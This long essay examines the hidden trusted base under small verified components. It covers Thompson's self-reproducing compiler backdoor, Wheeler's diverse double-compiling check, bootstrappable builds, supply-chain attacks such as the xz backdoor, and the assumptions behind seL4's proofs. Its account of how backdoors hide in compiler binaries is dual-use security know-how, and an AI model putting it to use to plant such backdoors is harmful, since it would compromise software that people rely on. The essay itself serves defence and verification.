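# The hidden trusted base beneath small verified components

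## What a trusted base is and why designers want it small

In computer security, a system's trusted computing base, or trusted base for short, is every part whose failure could break a given guarantee, such as that one user cannot read another's files or that a program accepts only valid mathematical proofs. Designers have tried for half a century to keep the trusted base small, because people can examine a small program completely but not a large one. A common method is to build a small checker, so that people can rely on its verdict instead of on the larger programs around it. The kernel of a proof assistant, for example, accepts or rejects each finished proof, regardless of how clever or faulty the software that found it was. But the checker itself depends on the compiler that translated it and the processor that runs it, and hardly anyone has examined those as closely as the checker.

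### What the definitions take in

Early definitions of the trusted base were narrow. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, described it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". That covered a security kernel (the core of an operating system that enforces the rules on who may read or change what) and the kinds of services that trusted programs outside the kernel supply. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, wanted designers to achieve security partly by physically separating a system's components and partly through trusted functions inside some of those components. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (1984), he complained that a security kernel tends to be "rather large, complex, and unstructured", and proposed a bottom layer that would only keep programs isolated from one another.

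The US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, define the trusted base more broadly. Under this definition, the base "contains all of the elements of the system responsible for supporting the security policy", as quoted in *Formal Verification of a Modern Boot Loader* (Constable, Sutton and colleagues, 2018). For an ordinary web server, the paper lists the hardware, the firmware, the boot loader that starts the operating system, the operating system and the web server software. It estimates that such a base could easily come to millions of lines of code.

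In computing, a "trusted" component is one you have to trust, whether or not you should. A footnote in Red Hat's *What is a Trusted Computing Base?* (2021) contrasts this with ordinary speech, where a trusted person is someone you can trust, whether or not you need to. A component that deserves to be relied on is called "trustworthy". Red Hat includes the processor in every trusted base, even though it concedes that nobody can at present measure or audit it in a meaningful way.

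The compiler is an older case. Looking back at the Orange Book in *What Must We Trust?*, Bellovin (2015) wrote that people had to trust the compiler even though it was too large to be trustworthy. The manual page alone for gcc, a widely used compiler, ran to about 90,000 words. Writing as news spread of malware that hid in disk drive firmware, he doubted that the idea of a trusted base still had a usable boundary. In a network of workstations, the file server supplied critical files to the other machines, yet people had not thought of it as part of the base. The term had come to mean, he wrote, "that stuff we have to trust, even if we don't know what it is". This is a fair complaint about the lists that engineers draw up, but a weaker one about the definition, because a part whose failure would break the guarantee belongs to the base whether or not anyone has listed it.

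### The reference monitor and economy of mechanism

The argument for a small trusted base goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, some of them writing their own programs. The study set out the conclusions of a panel that considered the main threat to be a malicious user with a legitimate account. The panel believed commercial systems had no defence against such a user because their designers had expected only accidents.

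The panel's remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be written as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted actions (read, write, execute) in the cells. Twenty years later, *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) described the monitor in much the same way, as a guard for each object that examines each request and decides whether to grant it.

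Anderson listed three requirements for the hardware and software that carry out these checks:

- The mechanism must be tamperproof. If a user can alter it, it protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Should designers exempt some programs from the checks, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and the other two requirements then apply to them as well.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and nobody has grounds for certifying the system.

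In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) wrote that requiring the mechanism to be small enough amounts to requiring that someone be able to prove it correct.

A Honeywell computer of the day, running the GCOS III operating system, failed on all three counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file or print a page, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism was far too large to analyse completely, since the operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. On tampering, Anderson cited only the number of successful break-ins during security exercises.

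In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned the preference for smallness into a general rule, economy of mechanism, which says to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still teaching their page of design rules to computer security students four decades later. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for the rule is specific to protection. People report errors in a word processor because the errors annoy them, but they don't notice an error that opens a forbidden path to somebody's data, because normal users do not try forbidden paths. Someone therefore has to look for such errors by reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which is feasible only if the design is small.

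The 1972 panel knew that reading the mechanism was not enough. Anderson asked that builders either certify their compilers free of trap doors (hidden ways around the protection) or check the compilers' output independently. The model assumed, however, that the hardware worked, and experience with large shared systems suggested that hardware faults had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. Attacks such as Spectre, which exploit processors working as designed, have since made that assumption much harder to rely on.

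### The layers under a checker

A compiler turns the code programmers write into instructions for a processor. It can mistranslate, and Ken Thompson showed that it can also carry a hidden backdoor. The runtime is the support code, such as memory management, that the compiled program needs while it runs. Firmware is software that manufacturers store in devices. It starts the machine before the operating system loads, and it also runs the small computers inside disk drives and webcams. The processor executes the instructions, and every layer above it depends on it to do so correctly.

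AI systems add more to the trusted base. A training framework is the software that computes and applies the updates by which a model learns. Other programs collect and filter the data it uses. An inference stack is the software and hardware that run the trained model to answer requests. A result about a model's mathematical description applies to the service people use only if the inference stack computes what the description specifies.

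Constable and colleagues name two ways to improve a trusted base: shrink it, or make what remains in it more trustworthy. Their own boot loader does some of each. It shrinks the base by using a special processor instruction that restarts the machine in a clean, isolated state, so the firmware that ran earlier in the start-up no longer has to be trusted. The guarantee now depends on that instruction and on a security chip that records which code the processor started. The base therefore contains less software, but part of the trust has moved to hardware that users cannot inspect.

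### What a proof delivers

Making a component more trustworthy can go as far as formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification. The method that Constable and colleagues took over from the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with such a proof, is data refinement. Write *A* for the specification and *C* for the program, both as mathematical objects. For every starting state *g* and every sequence of events *e*, the prover shows that

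execution(*C*, *g*, *e*) ⊆ execution(*A*, *g*, *e*)

In words, the program can do only what the specification allows. So if the specification guarantees that "if the system starts in a state with property *P*, it ends in a state with property *Q*", the same guarantee holds for the program. This is much stronger than testing, which covers only the cases that someone tried.

The object *C*, however, is a model of the program's source text. What runs is a set of electrical signals that a compiler and a chip between them have derived from that text. The full statement that a user of the proof may rely on is therefore conditional:

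If assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ hold, the property holds.

Typical assumptions are that the compiler translated the program faithfully, that the processor behaves as its model prescribes, and that the proof checker has no soundness bug, a defect that would let it accept something false. If one of these assumptions is false, the proof is still valid as mathematics, but it no longer gives a reason to expect the property to hold, though it may hold by luck. If a verified system violates its property and the proof is sound, at least one assumption is false, so engineers can search the list of assumptions for the cause. The proof and its list of assumptions don't help if engineers chose the wrong property to prove.

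### An illustrative sum

An invented example shows how the layers under a checker can outweigh it. Suppose that over some period the chance of a failure that breaks the guarantee is 0.1% for the checker, 0.5% for the compiler, 0.5% for the runtime and 0.2% for the processor. The chance that at least one of them fails is no greater than the sum:

0.1% + 0.5% + 0.5% + 0.2% = 1.3%

This upper limit holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the actual figure is about 1.29%. If they tend to occur together, it is lower, but never below 0.5%, the largest single term.

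If the designers make the checker ten times better, its term falls to 0.01% and the limit to 1.21%. Even a perfect checker would lower the limit only to 1.2%, while making the compiler ten times better would lower it to 0.85%. On these numbers, improving the checker further is close to the least useful work the designers could do.

The checker is still useful because it keeps the error rate of the program it checks out of the sum. Suppose that program is a large search program that is wrong 5% of the time. Without the checker, the limit would rise to 6.2%. However, the checker cannot remove the layers it shares with the search program.

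### Why an attacker changes the sum

The sum treats failures as accidents that occur at some rate, but an attacker chooses which layer to break. If a skilled team would need 1,000 days to break the checker, 300 for the processor, 60 for the runtime and 40 for the compiler (these numbers are also invented), it could defeat the guarantee with 40 days of work. In general, if breaking layer *i* takes effort *c*ᵢ, breaking the whole takes min(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ). Making the checker ten times harder to break leaves this minimum at 40 days. Hardening the compiler to 100 days raises it only to 60, because the attacker can break the runtime instead. Which layer is easiest to break also depends on the attacker. Someone who maintains a compiler has ways to attack it that a customer renting time on a shared machine does not, while the customer can attack the processor by timing it, which the maintainer cannot.

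It also matters whether a defect is accidental or planted. If an accidental defect shows up on one input in a billion, honest users may never meet it. A planted defect is usually designed to stay inactive until a chosen input arrives. Anderson described a trap door that a unique string of characters would open for a collaborating user, and warned that even where cleared staff had written an application, nobody could rule out a trap door in the software beneath it. Random testing is nearly useless against a planted defect, because whoever planted it chose a trigger that testers would not stumble on.

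An accidental defect that someone exploits falls between these two cases. Nobody planted it, but a person who finds it can supply the input that triggers it every time, even if only one input in a billion does. A failure rate measured among honest users therefore doesn't estimate the risk. Low rates of accidental failure in compilers or processors are evidence of reliability, but only weak evidence of security.

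### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these layers in several ways, which provide different kinds of evidence. Building a malicious compiler or a leaking program proves that a failure is possible, but doesn't measure how often real attacks occur. Careful verifiers also publish lists of assumptions with their proofs. These lists show what a guarantee depends on, though the assumptions may still be false.

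Searching for defects can show that an assumption is false but not that it is true, and the results depend on who searches and for how long. Anderson wrote that when a "tiger team", a group that tries to break into a system on its owner's behalf, finds nothing, the system's security remains unknown. At the time, every known team had found something. Controlled experiments are better at identifying causes. An experimenter who changes one layer, such as a model's training data, and holds the rest fixed can attribute the change in behaviour to that layer, although the experimental conditions may not occur outside the laboratory.

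To estimate how often failures occur, one needs records from running systems, where operators count the wrong results and broken services they encounter. These records include only the failures that somebody noticed, so they undercount faults that produce a wrong answer without an error message. Attempts to rebuild a compiler, a checker or a processor with proofs provide a different kind of evidence. A successful attempt shows that people can turn an assumption into a theorem, how much labour that takes and how much speed is lost. Its list of assumptions shows which layers people must still trust.

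## The compiler that hides its own backdoor, and how to detect it

In 1972 Anderson asked builders to certify that their compilers contained no trap doors. Two years later Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who evaluated the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force, saw why reading a compiler's source code could not prove this. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so an older version compiled each new one. An attacker could therefore put a trap door in the compiler's binary, the machine code that the computer runs, without changing the source. Karger and Schell wrote that "the trap door can maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled" (quoted in Wheeler's 2009 *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*). They thought such a trap door was harder to build than others but "quite practical to implement".

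Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a compiler that hid its own backdoor. He described it in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He credited the idea to an Air Force report on Multics that he could no longer find and listed in his references as "Unknown Air Force Document".

### Thompson's three stages

Thompson began with an old student game, writing a program that prints its own source code. The usual trick is to store the program's text in a string and print that string twice, once as character codes and once as ordinary text. Two properties of such a program matter later: another program can easily write it, and it can contain any amount of extra text, which it also prints.

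The second stage concerns facts recorded only in a binary. In C, programmers write `\n` inside a string to mean "new line". The C compiler is itself written in C, and its code for this case is roughly "if a backslash is followed by n, return `\n`". The number that stands for a new line appears nowhere in the source. The existing compiler binary supplies it when it compiles that line.

Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, for a vertical tab, to a compiler that compiles its own source. Writing "return `\v`" fails at first because the existing binary doesn't recognise the symbol. So the programmer writes the character's code, 11, then compiles the source and installs the result. The new binary recognises `\v`, so the programmer can now replace 11 with `\v` in the source. The number no longer appears there, but each later compiler gets it from the binary that compiled it, which in this case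 is harmless and even convenient.

In the third stage, Thompson used the same inheritance for a backdoor. He added code to the compiler that detected the source of the Unix login program and miscompiled it, so that login would accept a password of his choosing as well as the user's real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added a second piece that detected the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the output, using the self-reproducing technique of the first stage. He could then compile once, install the binary and delete both additions from the source.

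### Why reading the source finds nothing

Russ Cox, one of the developers of the Go programming language, ran Thompson's original code on a simulator of Sixth Edition Unix. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives the size of each binary, which makes the steps easy to follow:

| Compiler used | Source compiled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean compiler source | Clean compiler, 10,724 bytes |
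| Clean | Compiler source with the backdoor added | Infected compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Infected | Clean compiler source | Infected compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Infected | Clean login source | Login program that accepts the password "codenih" |

The third row is the important one. The source is clean, a reviewer could read every line of it, and the binary that comes out still has the backdoor. In symbols, write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that compiler *X* produces from source *s*. For the clean compiler *G* and the infected compiler *B*,

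c(*s*, *G*) = *G* and c(*s*, *B*) = *B*

with the same *s* in both. (Cox needed one extra round before the infected binary reproduced itself exactly, because the compiler stored the name of the source file in its output.) Both binaries regenerate themselves from the same text, so the text cannot tell anyone which of them is installed. Recompiling from source doesn't help either, since the infected compiler does the recompiling. The 2,194 extra bytes are visible, but only to somebody who knows how large a clean binary should be.

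In principle, an expert could read the machine code instead. Wheeler considers this impractical for industrial compilers, which are large and change often. He also reports that Thompson's demonstration altered the disassembler, the tool that displays machine code in readable form, to hide the backdoor. The code that Cox ran targets only login and the compiler, so Thompson may have used more code than the surviving files contain.

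### What Thompson's own code showed

Thompson said at a conference in March 2023 that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox wrote to him that September and got it. The backdoor is 99 lines of C and a 20-line shell script. Cox used the file dates and the Unix versions it works with to date it between June 1974 and June 1975.

Thompson's code simply replaces text as the compiler reads it in. Cox was surprised by how small it was, because he had imagined intricate matching deep inside the compiler. The code looks for one particular line in the login source and appends a check for the secret password to it. It recognizes the compiler's source in the same way, by a few distinctive lines. If a user asks to see the text after this early stage of processing, the code does nothing, since the inserted lines would show. Cox also wrote a version for the present-day Go compiler,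 and his change survived a rebuild from clean source, so the attack doesn't depend on a quirk of 1970s software.

Thompson tried it on colleagues. By his account he let another group at Bell Labs take the infected compiler "in a very controlled sense" and watched whether they would find the backdoor. Cox, comparing several tellings that differ in small details, concluded that this was the PWB group and that the compiler went no further. The group noticed that their compiler grew each time it compiled itself. A bug in Thompson's code added an extra zero byte to a string at every generation. (Cox points out that the file must really have grown by two bytes at every second compilation, because Unix rounded the size up to an even number.)

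For years Wheeler wrote that nobody ever detected the attack. He corrects this in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, citing a 2021 message in which Thompson recalled that the group "played with it until they broke the quine part", meaning the self-reproduction. Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found. The version Thompson kept doesn't have the bug.

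The demonstration proves that a compiler can carry a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source and survives recompilation, and that one capable programmer can build it in about 120 lines. We can't use it to estimate how many compilers carry one today, because it was a single release to a single group by someone who meant no harm. The group's discovery also doesn't suggest that such attacks are usually found, because the growing file was a mistake that an attacker could catch by compiling twice and comparing the results.

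The code has a practical weakness because it depends on exact lines of text. A programmer who rewrote one of those lines in login for an unrelated reason would disable the secret password, and a similar edit to the compiler would end the infection at the next rebuild. Wheeler calls this fragility and warns defenders not to rely on it. An attacker can plant many narrow triggers so that some survive, and programmers may mistake a malfunctioning one for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

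### Compiling twice

Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead, where the defect would be even harder to find. Wheeler accepts that everybody has to rely on other people's work, but he was troubled that nobody had a practical way to check independently that a compiler's binary matched its source.

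Henry Spencer, a programmer, had sketched such a check in a short mailing-list message in 1998. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper that he first presented in 2005, worked it out in detail. Let *A* be the suspect compiler binary, *s* the source that supposedly produced it, and *T* a second compiler from somewhere else. The tester then does the following:

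1. Compile *s* with *A* and check that the result equals *A*. This control shows whether the tester can reproduce the binary at all. An infected compiler passes it too.
2. Compile *s* with *T*. Call the result *A*₁ = c(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *A*₁. Call the result *A*₂ = c(*s*, *A*₁).
4. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, bit for bit.

The comparison works even though different compilers produce different machine code, so that *A*₁ will normally look nothing like *A*. *A*₁ is a translation of *s*, and if *A* is honest, *A* is also a translation of *s*. The two are then the same program in different machine code, so they must produce the same output when given the same input. In step 3 that input is *s*, so if *A* is honest, *A*₂ equals *A*. A backdoor in *A* can't get into *A*₂, because *A* never runs in steps 2 and 3.

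Checking the Unix compiler above with an honest second compiler would have produced a clean binary of 10,724 bytes at step 3. The infected binary was 12,918 bytes, so the comparison would have failed at once.

In his dissertation, Wheeler extended the method to compilers that did not compile themselves. If an older compiler with source *s*ₚ produced *A*, the tester compiles *s*ₚ with *T* in step 2 and then compiles *s* with the result. He also used an automated theorem prover to show that, under his assumptions, a match implies that the binary corresponds to its source.

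For the test to work, the compiler that *s* describes must be deterministic, producing the same output every time from the same input. *T* must accept every construct in the source, including non-standard ones, and give each its intended meaning. The tester must hold constant anything else that affects the output, such as option settings. Above all, neither *T* nor the machines used for the test may contain a backdoor that reacts to *s* in the same way as the one in *A*. *T* can otherwise be slow, limited, or even malicious towards some other program. A compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness would be a good choice for *T*, but the method doesn't require one.

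*T* may be too slow or produce poor code, but a better reason not to use it for everything is that an attacker would then need to corrupt only *T*. When *T* serves as a check on *A*, the attacker must corrupt both, and in matching ways. With stacked layers, the attacker can just break the easiest one. The check adds this protection only if no single person or shared ancestor gives access to both compilers. The defender can also choose *T* after the attack has taken place, or write a new one.

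John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiments in the 1980s cast some doubt on this reasoning. They found that programmers working separately from one specification tended to make mistakes on the same inputs, so their programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that those programs had to agree on a million test inputs, while here only the compiler's own source matters, and that two teams are unlikely to write the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. His reply is convincing about accidents, but against a deliberate attacker, the strength of the test depends on how separate the two compilers' authors and ancestry are.

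### What Wheeler tested

He first tested tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The binaries did not match, and after a long search he traced the difference to two innocent faults in tcc. One was a bug in how it handled certain 8-bit numbers, which made it produce longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself. The other was that it stored a 10-byte number in 12 bytes and never set the last two, which held whatever was already in memory. With both faults patched, the binaries matched exactly. A mismatch therefore shows only that some assumption has failed, and finding which one can take days of work on machine code.

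Wheeler next tested his procedure on a compiler with a real backdoor. Wolfgang Goerigk, who studied the formal correctness of compilers, had written two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one malicious, and each reproduced itself when it compiled the correct source. Wheeler's procedure reproduced the correct binary but not the malicious one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which a correct compiler doesn't need. This is good direct evidence that the procedure can detect a backdoor, although the test used a toy compiler and Wheeler already knew about its backdoor.

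Wheeler tested whether the method scales by applying it to GCC. He first tried to recreate the GCC binary that came with Fedora, but failed because the Fedora project had not recorded enough about how it built the binary. He instead built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and checked it with Intel's compiler, which could not easily compile several newer versions of GCC. The output contained the path of his working directory, so he had to keep that path constant. He also found that GCC's build procedure, contrary to its documentation, copied one library from an early stage instead of rebuilding it, which mixed the output of two compilers in one program. Once he corrected the procedure, the results were identical.

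So the method works on an industrial compiler. But Wheeler never tested the GCC binaries that Fedora's users were running, and his check left out the assembler, the linker, the C library and the operating system. He argues that a tester can include them by treating them all as part of "the compiler". That is true in principle, but it would take much more work.

A match also doesn't show that the source itself is harmless. In 2016 programmers found that Microsoft's Visual Studio was inserting usage-reporting calls into the programs it compiled, and Wheeler's test typically could not have caught that. An attacker might also put a self-reproducing backdoor into the source of one release and remove it from the next. Reviewers who read only the later source would find nothing, but its binary, compiled with the earlier release, would still contain the backdoor. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating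 the test for every release.

### Reproducible builds

The bit-for-bit comparison works only if building the same program twice produces the same file. Ordinary build procedures don't ensure this, because they put the time, the directory or the user's name into the output, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. The volunteers who run Debian, a version of Linux, have worked for years to make all its packages reproducible, and the developers of the privacy-focused system Tails publish instructions so that anyone can rebuild its image and compare.

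Reproducible builds defend well against tampering between the source and the finished file. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, intruders infected the company's build system with malware that inserted a backdoor while the product was being compiled. Wheeler recommends independent rebuilding to counter such attacks, because an outsider who compiled the real source elsewhere would get a different file.

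Reproducibility alone is not enough against Thompson's attack. If ten people rebuild a program with the same infected compiler, they get ten identical copies of the backdoor. At least one person has to use a compiler with a different history.

The Go developers approached this by avoiding self-compilation. Each version of the Go compiler builds with an earlier release, back to version 1.4, whose source is in C. According to Cox, this leaves nowhere for a backdoor that exists only in a binary to hide, and he and his colleagues have used the chain to verify Ubuntu's copy of Go without running Ubuntu. The argument holds only for the Go part of the chain, because somebody still has to compile version 1.4 with a C compiler, which was itself built with an earlier compiler.

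### Starting from a few hundred bytes

The goal of bootstrappable builds is to start from a binary small enough for a person to check every byte, and to build everything else from source. The stage0 project starts with hex0, a program that reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the bytes they represent. The source of hex0 is a commented list of its own bytes, so a reader can check it against the processor's manual. Developers use hex0 to build a slightly better assembler, then a compiler for a small part of C, and after several more steps tcc, an old version of GCC and then a modern one.

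In 2023 the developers of Guix, a Linux-based operating system, announced that they could build its packages from a 357-byte hex0 binary. Thompson's infected compiler was 36 times as large, and nobody reads a modern compiler's binary. Laurent Huberdeau's work of January 2026 instead starts a C toolchain from the Unix command shell.

Mes, a small interpreter and C compiler, is an important link in the Guix chain, and its developers have applied Wheeler's method to it. They compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and arrived at the same Mes binary each time, bit for bit. Wheeler believes this was the first time anyone else had publicly used his method. He was pleased but had reservations, because all three checks used GCC and the systems shared much of their other software, including the Linux kernel. The developers later repeated the test with tcc, though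 he found few details of that run.

The trusted base extends beyond the 357 bytes. When Guix builds from them, they run on a prebuilt Linux kernel thousands of times their size, and a prebuilt interpreter carries out the build steps. Either could in principle detect the build and tamper with it. The builder-hex0 project addresses the kernel problem with a tiny kernel that itself starts from hex0, and its developers have used it to build a C compiler. The firmware and processor beneath the kernel are still part of the trusted base.

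Wheeler's comparison is much harder to do with chips, because nobody has a cheap way to establish that two chips are identical. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor, A2, whose hidden addition needed as little as one logic gate and activated only after an unlikely sequence of events. X-ray methods may one day let a designer compare a finished chip with its plans. Gabriel Somlo instead built a computer from a reprogrammable chip and an open processor design, so that the chip's maker knows less about what it will do. The computer can build its own software and hardware design, but in 2020 it ran at about 65 MHz, a small fraction of the speed of an ordinary laptop.

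### Attacks on real build tools

Attackers have targeted real compilers and build tools, but the well-documented cases differ from Thompson's. The closest is Win32.Induc, a virus that researchers discovered in 2009. It altered installations of Delphi, a programming tool for Windows, so that every program compiled there carried the virus (Wheeler). Running one of those programs on another machine with Delphi infected that installation too. Developers thus distributed the virus even though their own source code contained no trace of it. But Induc spread from machine to machine like other viruses, and it did not need to survive a rebuild of the compiler from clean source, which is the hard part of Thompson's design.

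XcodeGhost, discovered in 2015, was a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing iPhone programs. Developers who used it unknowingly added malicious code to their apps. The security company FireEye put the number of infected apps at more than 4,000. WeChat and Angry Birds 2 were among them. The counterfeit did not reproduce itself, and developers could have avoided it by getting Xcode from Apple, whereas in Thompson's scenario the official copy is infected.

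In Operation ShadowHammer, which Kaspersky Lab disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in the programming tools of at least three game companies so that the tools used a tampered library with a similar name. Octopus Scanner, reported in 2020, infected projects made with the NetBeans programming tool and spread through the files those projects produced.

Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years helping to maintain xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include, and then in 2024 published two releases with a backdoor aimed at the program that handles remote logins. They hid the code in files that looked like test data. A script that unpacked it during the build was in the release archives but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins on his machine had become about half a second slower.

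No compiler was compromised in that case, so a double compilation would have found nothing wrong, and anyone rebuilding from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the script. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud reproduced itself without touching a compiler. The worm, whose code anybody could read, stole the credentials of people who publish JavaScript packages and used them to release infected versions of their other packages.

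These attackers had easier routes than Thompson's. As Cox observes, hardly anybody checks that a distributed binary matches its source, and programmers routinely run code published by strangers, so few attackers need a self-reproducing compiler. If defenders close the easier routes, more attackers may need one.

The closest reported case to a malicious use of Thompson's full design is a story that programmer Mike Stute told on a website, which Wheeler repeats. In his account, a former graduate student had altered a compiler to insert messages into one program and a secret password into login, and the compiler reinfected itself when Stute's team recompiled it from source. Nobody seems to have confirmed the story independently. The lack of better-documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because they can be hard to notice. Stute found the altered compiler only after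 15 days of trying to work out why his changes to a program would not take effect.

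## What proofs of operating systems and compilers assume, and the defects found there

A compiler with no backdoor can still mistranslate a program that has been proved correct. The published assumptions of verified systems show what their proofs don't cover, and searches for defects have found errors in those parts.

### What the seL4 proof covers and assumes

seL4 is a microkernel. It manages threads, memory and messages between programs, and leaves almost all device drivers to programs that run outside it. In 2009 its developers finished a proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that its C code does only what the specification allows. According to Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, the proof ran to about 200,000 lines, too many for anyone on the team to keep in their head. The project took about 25 person-years. About 12 of these went into the kernel itself,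 at a cost of just under $350 per line of C, and most of the rest went into tools and libraries.

The proof rules out buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other common programming errors. For some processors, the developers have also proved that a program cannot change data (integrity) or learn about it (confidentiality) without authorisation.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the developers still take on trust:

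- Assembly code: about 340 lines on ARM processors and a similar amount on others. It mainly handles entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to the hardware.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines that bring the kernel into its initial state. The proof describes the kernel only after they have run.
- Cache and address-translation management: a processor keeps copies of recently used data and address translations, and the kernel has to clear them at the right moments. If it left an old translation in place, a program might still reach memory that the kernel had since given to another.
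- Hardware: the processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that write to memory directly: the machine either has none or they don't misbehave.
- Side channels: the hardware model includes every route by which information can leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption, and the developers know it to be false, because the model leaves out timing.

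The correct behavior of virtual memory is partly proved and partly assumed. The kernel's own reads and writes pass through the address translation that it controls, so a mistake there could change what the kernel's code does. The developers assume that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and they justify this by proving a set of conditions about the kernel. But the machine-checked proof doesn't ensure that the set is complete, and the developers admit that readers have to trust them to have found every condition. Any list of assumptions may be incomplete in the same way, though few people who verify software say so this plainly.

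The assumption about devices is probably the hardest for a product to meet. A network card writes incoming data straight into memory, bypassing the checks the processor applies to programs. Even an unprivileged driver can therefore cause the card to overwrite the kernel by giving it a wrong address. The developers conclude that anyone who wants the proof to hold for a product must also verify the drivers of such devices.

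Verifying device drivers took a long time to become practical. In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) wrote and verified a driver for a popular Ethernet card, for use in an operating system built on seL4. As far as they knew, this was the first verification of a realistic, fast driver for a non-trivial device, and it came 16 years after the proof of the seL4 kernel. The work took about three person-months and was done by a team member with no earlier experience of verification. They wrote the driver in Pancake, a small language of their own. The correctness proof of Pancake's compiler reuses the proof of another verified compiler, CakeML, but the compiler's main theorem doesn't yet cover the calls that the operating system makes into the driver after start-up.

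### Taking the compiler out of the base

Klein's early list of assumptions included the compiler and the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program. One way to remove these assumptions would have been to compile seL4 with a verified compiler. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, tried this with CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in the proof assistant Coq, but found the result unsatisfactory. Kernel programmers sometimes break the C standard on purpose, and in those places CompCert's proof might give a line of C a different meaning than the kernel's proof does. The two proofs could not then be combined, even though each was correct.

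They used translation validation instead, which checks one particular output of a compiler against its input. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A parser turns the kernel's C code into a mathematical object in Isabelle/HOL. The existing kernel proof is about this same object.
2. A second tool, in a proof assistant called HOL4, turns the machine code into mathematical functions. It uses a formal model of ARM instructions, and on each run it proves that the functions match the machine code under that model.
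3. Converters put both versions into one simple language of flow graphs, in which each node computes a value, chooses a branch or calls a function.
4. Two SMT solvers, programs that decide automatically whether certain logical formulas can be true, help to prove that each function in the machine code does only what the corresponding C function may do.

The result joins onto the earlier proof:

execution(machine code) ⊆ execution(C code) ⊆ execution(specification)

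The C standard lets a compiler assume, for instance, that adding two signed numbers never produces a result too large to store, and optimise on that basis. Without the same assumption, the solvers could report a correct optimisation as an error. The parser therefore inserts a check wherever the standard imposes such a rule. The kernel proof had already established that all these checks succeed, so the solvers could assume that they do.

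Since both proofs share one mathematical object, it no longer matters whether the parser follows the C standard. If the parser and the compiler misread a line in the same way, the machine code still meets the specification. Any difference between their readings makes the comparison fail, so the verifiers find out.

Sewell and colleagues handled all 9,500 lines of C that the earlier proof covered. The compiler, an unmodified gcc, had turned them into 11,736 instructions. They had to use a lower optimisation setting than usual, which made calls to the kernel 15 to 20% slower, and they adjusted the source so that its data structures contained no gaps. At the usual setting they could prove most of the functions that had no loops.

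seL4's translation validation replaced trust in gcc with trust in the validation tools, the solvers and the model of ARM instructions, which other work had tested extensively against real chips. This is a good exchange because an error in the tools causes harm only if it hides a real error by gcc. But seL4's developers concede that the two solvers don't provide the same assurance as the proof assistants. In *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, Sewell (2014) tried to redo the solvers' part inside Isabelle/HOL, where a small kernel would check each step. He had worked out the theory, but his worked example was still incomplete.

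### Which assumptions still hold in 2026

Translation validation applies to one binary at a time, so someone has to adapt it to each processor family. The table shows the proofs that seL4's *Verified Configurations* listed as finished as of May 2026.

| Processor | Finished proofs | Machine code checked against C? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM, Sabre Lite board | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, system initialisation | Yes |
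| 32-bit ARM, three other boards | Functional correctness | No |
| 64-bit ARM, Jetson TX2 | Functional correctness (integrity in progress) | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness | No |

The compiler and linker are therefore outside the trusted base on only one 32-bit board. They must still be trusted on every other processor in the table, including the 64-bit ones that most new products use. The x86 proof also omits the fast path, an optimised route for common messages between programs, and the RISC-V proof of the fast path is unfinished.

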